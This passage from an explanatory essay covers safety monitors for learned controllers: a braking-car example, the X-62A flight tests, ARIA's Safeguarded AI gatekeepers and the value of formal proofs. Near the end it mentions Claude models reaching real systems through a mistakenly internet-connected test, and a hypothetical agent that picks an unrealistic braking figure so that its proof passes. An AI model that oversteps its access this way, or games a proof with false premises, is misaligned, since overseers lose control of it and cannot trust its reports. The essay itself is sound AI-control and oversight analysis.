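| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s², half braking |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s², full braking |

If the learned controller's command is below the limit, the monitor passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the monitor substitutes the limit. The brakes can always satisfy the condition, because at full braking u = −a and dh/dt is zero. This proves that a car that starts with h ≥ 0 never hits the wall, whatever the learned controller commands.

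A plain Simplex monitor would instead leave the controller alone until the last moment and then brake fully. But it cannot wait until 40 metres, because it checks the car only at intervals. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the usual remedy, a margin that covers the furthest the state could move before the next check. Suppose the checks are half a second apart and the controller could accelerate at 3 m/s². Between checks, the car could cover 10.4 metres and reach 21.5 m/s, and it would then need 46.2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to take over at about 57 metres.

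### The same proof on a wet road

On a wet road the brakes might give only 3 m/s². From 20 m/s the car then needs 400/6 ≈ 67 metres. The monitor in the table still assumes 5 m/s², so it lets the car hold its speed at 60 metres, where it is already too late to stop. If full braking begins at 40 metres, the car hits the wall at

√(400 − 2·3·40) ≈ 12.6 m/s,

or about 45 km/h. The proof contains no mistake. It concerns a car with better brakes.

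The designer could assume 3 m/s² from the start. The guarantee would then hold on wet and dry roads, but the car would have to start braking 27 metres earlier than necessary in good weather. To cover ice, where the brakes might give 1 m/s², the designer would have to allow 200 metres for braking. A monitor built for the worst road would make the car so slow that its owner would want to switch the monitor off.

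Measuring the road's grip as the car drives would allow a less cautious limit, but the guarantee would then depend on that measurement as well as on d. In a driverless car, d, the distance to an obstacle, often comes from a neural network that interprets camera images. If the network misses the obstacle, the monitor computes a large h and lets the car continue. A monitor adds the most protection when it has its own simple sensors.

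### Learned controllers in a fighter aircraft

Most aircraft cannot stop and wait as a car can, so their backup has to be a manoeuvre they can safely sustain, such as level flight or a circle. Military aircraft already carry such monitors for human pilots. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force had begun installing the system less than two years earlier.

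The US Air Force Test Pilot School, working with the defence research agency DARPA, has flown learned controllers under similar protection on its X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the AI agents learned to dogfight in billions of simulated engagements and consistently beat human pilots in simulation. Those simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the developers added one before the agents flew a real aircraft. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) dates the first flight tests to December 2022 and April 2023. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

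According to The Air Current, the "safety trips" that protected the aircraft monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. The system dates from the late 1990s, and the school deliberately left it unchanged when it installed the AI. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said every test had been low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

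Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. In the dogfights, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, and the safety pilots never had to use their switch. Officials would not release the results, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024).

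The unused switch is weaker evidence about the agents than it sounds, because an automatic trip would disconnect an agent without anyone touching the switch, and Kohler does not report how many trips there were. Even 21 flights without a loss would give only a 14 percent upper bound on the chance of a loss per flight by the 3/n rule, and the software kept changing between flights. The evidence for the safety trips is better, since they had protected the aircraft from experimental controllers for over twenty years. The X-62A has the structure of Simplex, with a human pilot as the final backup, but its trips are supported by a record of use rather than a proof.

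### A proved filter in flight

In September 2024 the school tested a monitor backed by a theorem on the same aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues describe the monitor, called Guardrails, in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Human pilots flew all 14 tests and deliberately tried to break the limits.

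Guardrails continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, from the aircraft's current state. The smallest safety margin along that simulated path serves as h. The aircraft then receives a mixture of two commands:

command = (1 − λ)·(pilot's command) + λ·(backup's command), with λ = e^(−βh).

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. As h approaches zero, λ approaches 1 and the backup takes over. The constant β sets how close to the limit this happens.

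The aircraft stayed between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and within its permitted airspace, but it exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. Guardrails had capped the command at 4 g on the assumption that the aircraft would approach the commanded value smoothly, but the real response was more complicated and overshot. As on the wet road, the model was wrong about how the machine responds, though here the error was small. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and left out wind.

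When a pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down. As the aircraft neared the limit, λ rose and the backup pushed it away. Then λ fell, and the pilot's command brought the aircraft back. This is a mild form of hunting, and the safety theorem does not exclude it, because an aircraft can oscillate indefinitely without crossing a limit. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the motion by taking more control from the pilot, but chose not to.

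The flights did not test the filter on a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had tested a similar filter around a neural network in a simulated X-62A. The filter prevented violations after the researchers tuned its settings.

Learned controllers have since flown new tasks on the real aircraft. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports tests of an agent that evades missiles, again with pilots on board who could disconnect it. Defence Industry Europe adds that the project tested algorithms that measure how closely real flight matches the simulation. These measurements address the wet-road problem, since a monitor could use them to become more conservative when the aircraft stops behaving like its model.

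In April 2026 an agent used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft 27 times in eight flights, according to Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a parallel programme tested both an outside supplier's agent and stronger safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users.

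In 2024 the school's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, told Breaking Defense that there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. Hobbs and colleagues think monitors could make certification possible in the near term, because a regulator would mainly have to examine the monitor. They add that a monitor should increase confidence in a controller, not make that confidence unnecessary. If the monitor has to intervene every few seconds, the aircraft may stay safe, but it will not complete a mission.

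### Extending the idea to general AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a similar approach for AI systems in general. Their paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks developers to supply:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, and which others can check.

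For the car, the world model is two equations, one for how the distance d changes with speed and one for how the brakes change the speed. The specification is d ≥ 0, and the proof takes a few lines of algebra. The guarantee can also be a bound on a probability, for instance that, according to the model, the chance of a given harm is below one in a million.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, backed this approach with £59 million through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple directed. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical domains under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper", itself built with AI, would check what another AI system proposed to do. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* names energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications among the intended uses. A successful demonstration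 was also meant to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for this. Dalrymple stopped the selection and explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published in November 2025. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the abilities the grant was supposed to produce. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs.

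ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It explains on its programme page that it had assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, that rapid progress had disproved this, and that cybersecurity was the most urgent place to use guarantees. When Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director, ARIA said that early work would probably concentrate on cybersecurity and microelectronics. It has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In a later call, ARIA accepts that attackers have other ways in, but argues that closing this one would let defenders concentrate on the rest.

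In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann gives a second reason for the change. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Physical systems remain a longer-term goal. One design she describes has the Simplex architecture, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, and a certificate for the behaviour of all three together.

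ARIA's change of direction took the programme to the field where models are easiest to get. A computer program is already a formal object, so engineers can prove things about its code directly. For a power grid or a clinical trial, someone has to write the equations first. The new projects will therefore provide little evidence about whether the original plan could have worked. The change itself is not evidence that physical systems are too hard to model, and ARIA did not say that it had found them to be.

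### Objections and replies

The software engineer Andrew Dickson criticised the whole approach in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it. The threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve living things and societies that nobody can model accurately. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to apply it. Dickson also doubted that AI would make such modelling much easier before it became dangerous itself.

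Supporters can reply that a model need not be accurate if it is cautious. The designer of the car's monitor needs only a value that the road's grip never falls below, not the grip itself. Ammann wants the programme's modelling language to handle this kind of uncertainty, where people know the range of possibilities but not their probabilities. The reply works for brakes because the range is fairly narrow and stopping is nearly always an option. It works much less well for biology, because nobody can bound the harm that an unfamiliar DNA sequence might do. A cautious monitor on a DNA-printing machine would have to reject every sequence that experts had not already approved. This would be a useful safeguard, but it would block much of the research that people buy the machine for.

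Some harms are hard to specify even with a perfect model. Most people would want an AI system not to manipulate its users, but nobody has a formula that separates manipulation from honest persuasion. People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Ammann treats this as an open problem and wants methods for groups of affected people to deliberate about specifications. One of her proposals is to limit how much an action raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This limit is precise enough to use in a proof, but someone still has to define the harm, and doing nothing can be harmful, for example when a patient needs treatment.

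A more promising reply is to restrict what the system can reach instead of trying to specify harm. "No data leaves this network except through this channel" is an exact specification, and proving it requires a model of the network, not of people. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall. Such a firewall could have prevented the incidents in which Claude models reached real systems because someone had connected a test to the internet by mistake, provided the firewall's rules didn't contain the same mistake. It would do less for an agent that needs the internet for its work, because a rule about data can block a message but can't determine whether the message will deceive the person who reads it.

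Dickson's point about symbols also applies to software, though with less force. A proof about a program assumes that the processor carries out instructions correctly and that the machine is running the verified program. Ammann acknowledges that anyone relying on a proof needs a good reason to think it applies to the system they are using. She cites encouraging results from a DARPA programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

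### What cheaper proofs change

For a long time the most practical objection was the effort of writing proofs, which Ammann notes has historically grown steeply with the size of the system. AI has greatly reduced that effort. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, finished it in 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A month earlier, Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days.

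These agents had published human proofs to follow, which the designer of a new controller would not have. But the language model that Cao and colleagues used on small control problems had to find its own certificates, and it usually did so within minutes. For systems of that size with known equations, the effort of finding a proof is no longer a good reason to skip it.

Before engineers can prove that a system is safe, they have to describe it mathematically, and measurements can show that the description is wrong. Mathematicians trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem didn't have this problem. They had agreed for centuries on the statement to be proved, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and it didn't depend on any measurement. To prepare for AI in drug supply chains, one of ARIA's teams interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical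 models of how it works. Agents can speed up some of this work, such as turning interview notes into equations, but the knowledge still has to come from the people who run the warehouses.

Models and specifications are therefore now the main bottleneck for small controllers, monitors and ordinary software. For large neural networks, proof is still a bottleneck too, and better AI may find shortcuts for only some of them. Developers cannot yet solve this by writing a good specification, but they can avoid proving anything about the network itself by putting a proved monitor around it, provided the monitor enforces a limit that a simple program can check.

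When proofs take little effort to produce, a bad premise is also easier to miss. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to prove that a car never hits the wall, and lets it choose the value for the car's braking deceleration. If the agent assumes 50 m/s², ten times what the brakes can do, the safety condition becomes easier to meet. On that assumption, the car needs only 4 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and a proof checker will accept every line of the proof.

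Ammann expects that as agents write more of the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, and she wants tools that help people examine them. An agent could do part of this work by searching for situations that a specification permits but its owner would hate, much as the verifier for ACAS Xu exposed a property that its designers no longer wanted. It could also list every number that a proof relies on but does not derive, so that a reviewer reads one page instead of thousands. For the car, that page would include the braking figure, and the reviewer would need tests on wet roads to know whether to accept it.
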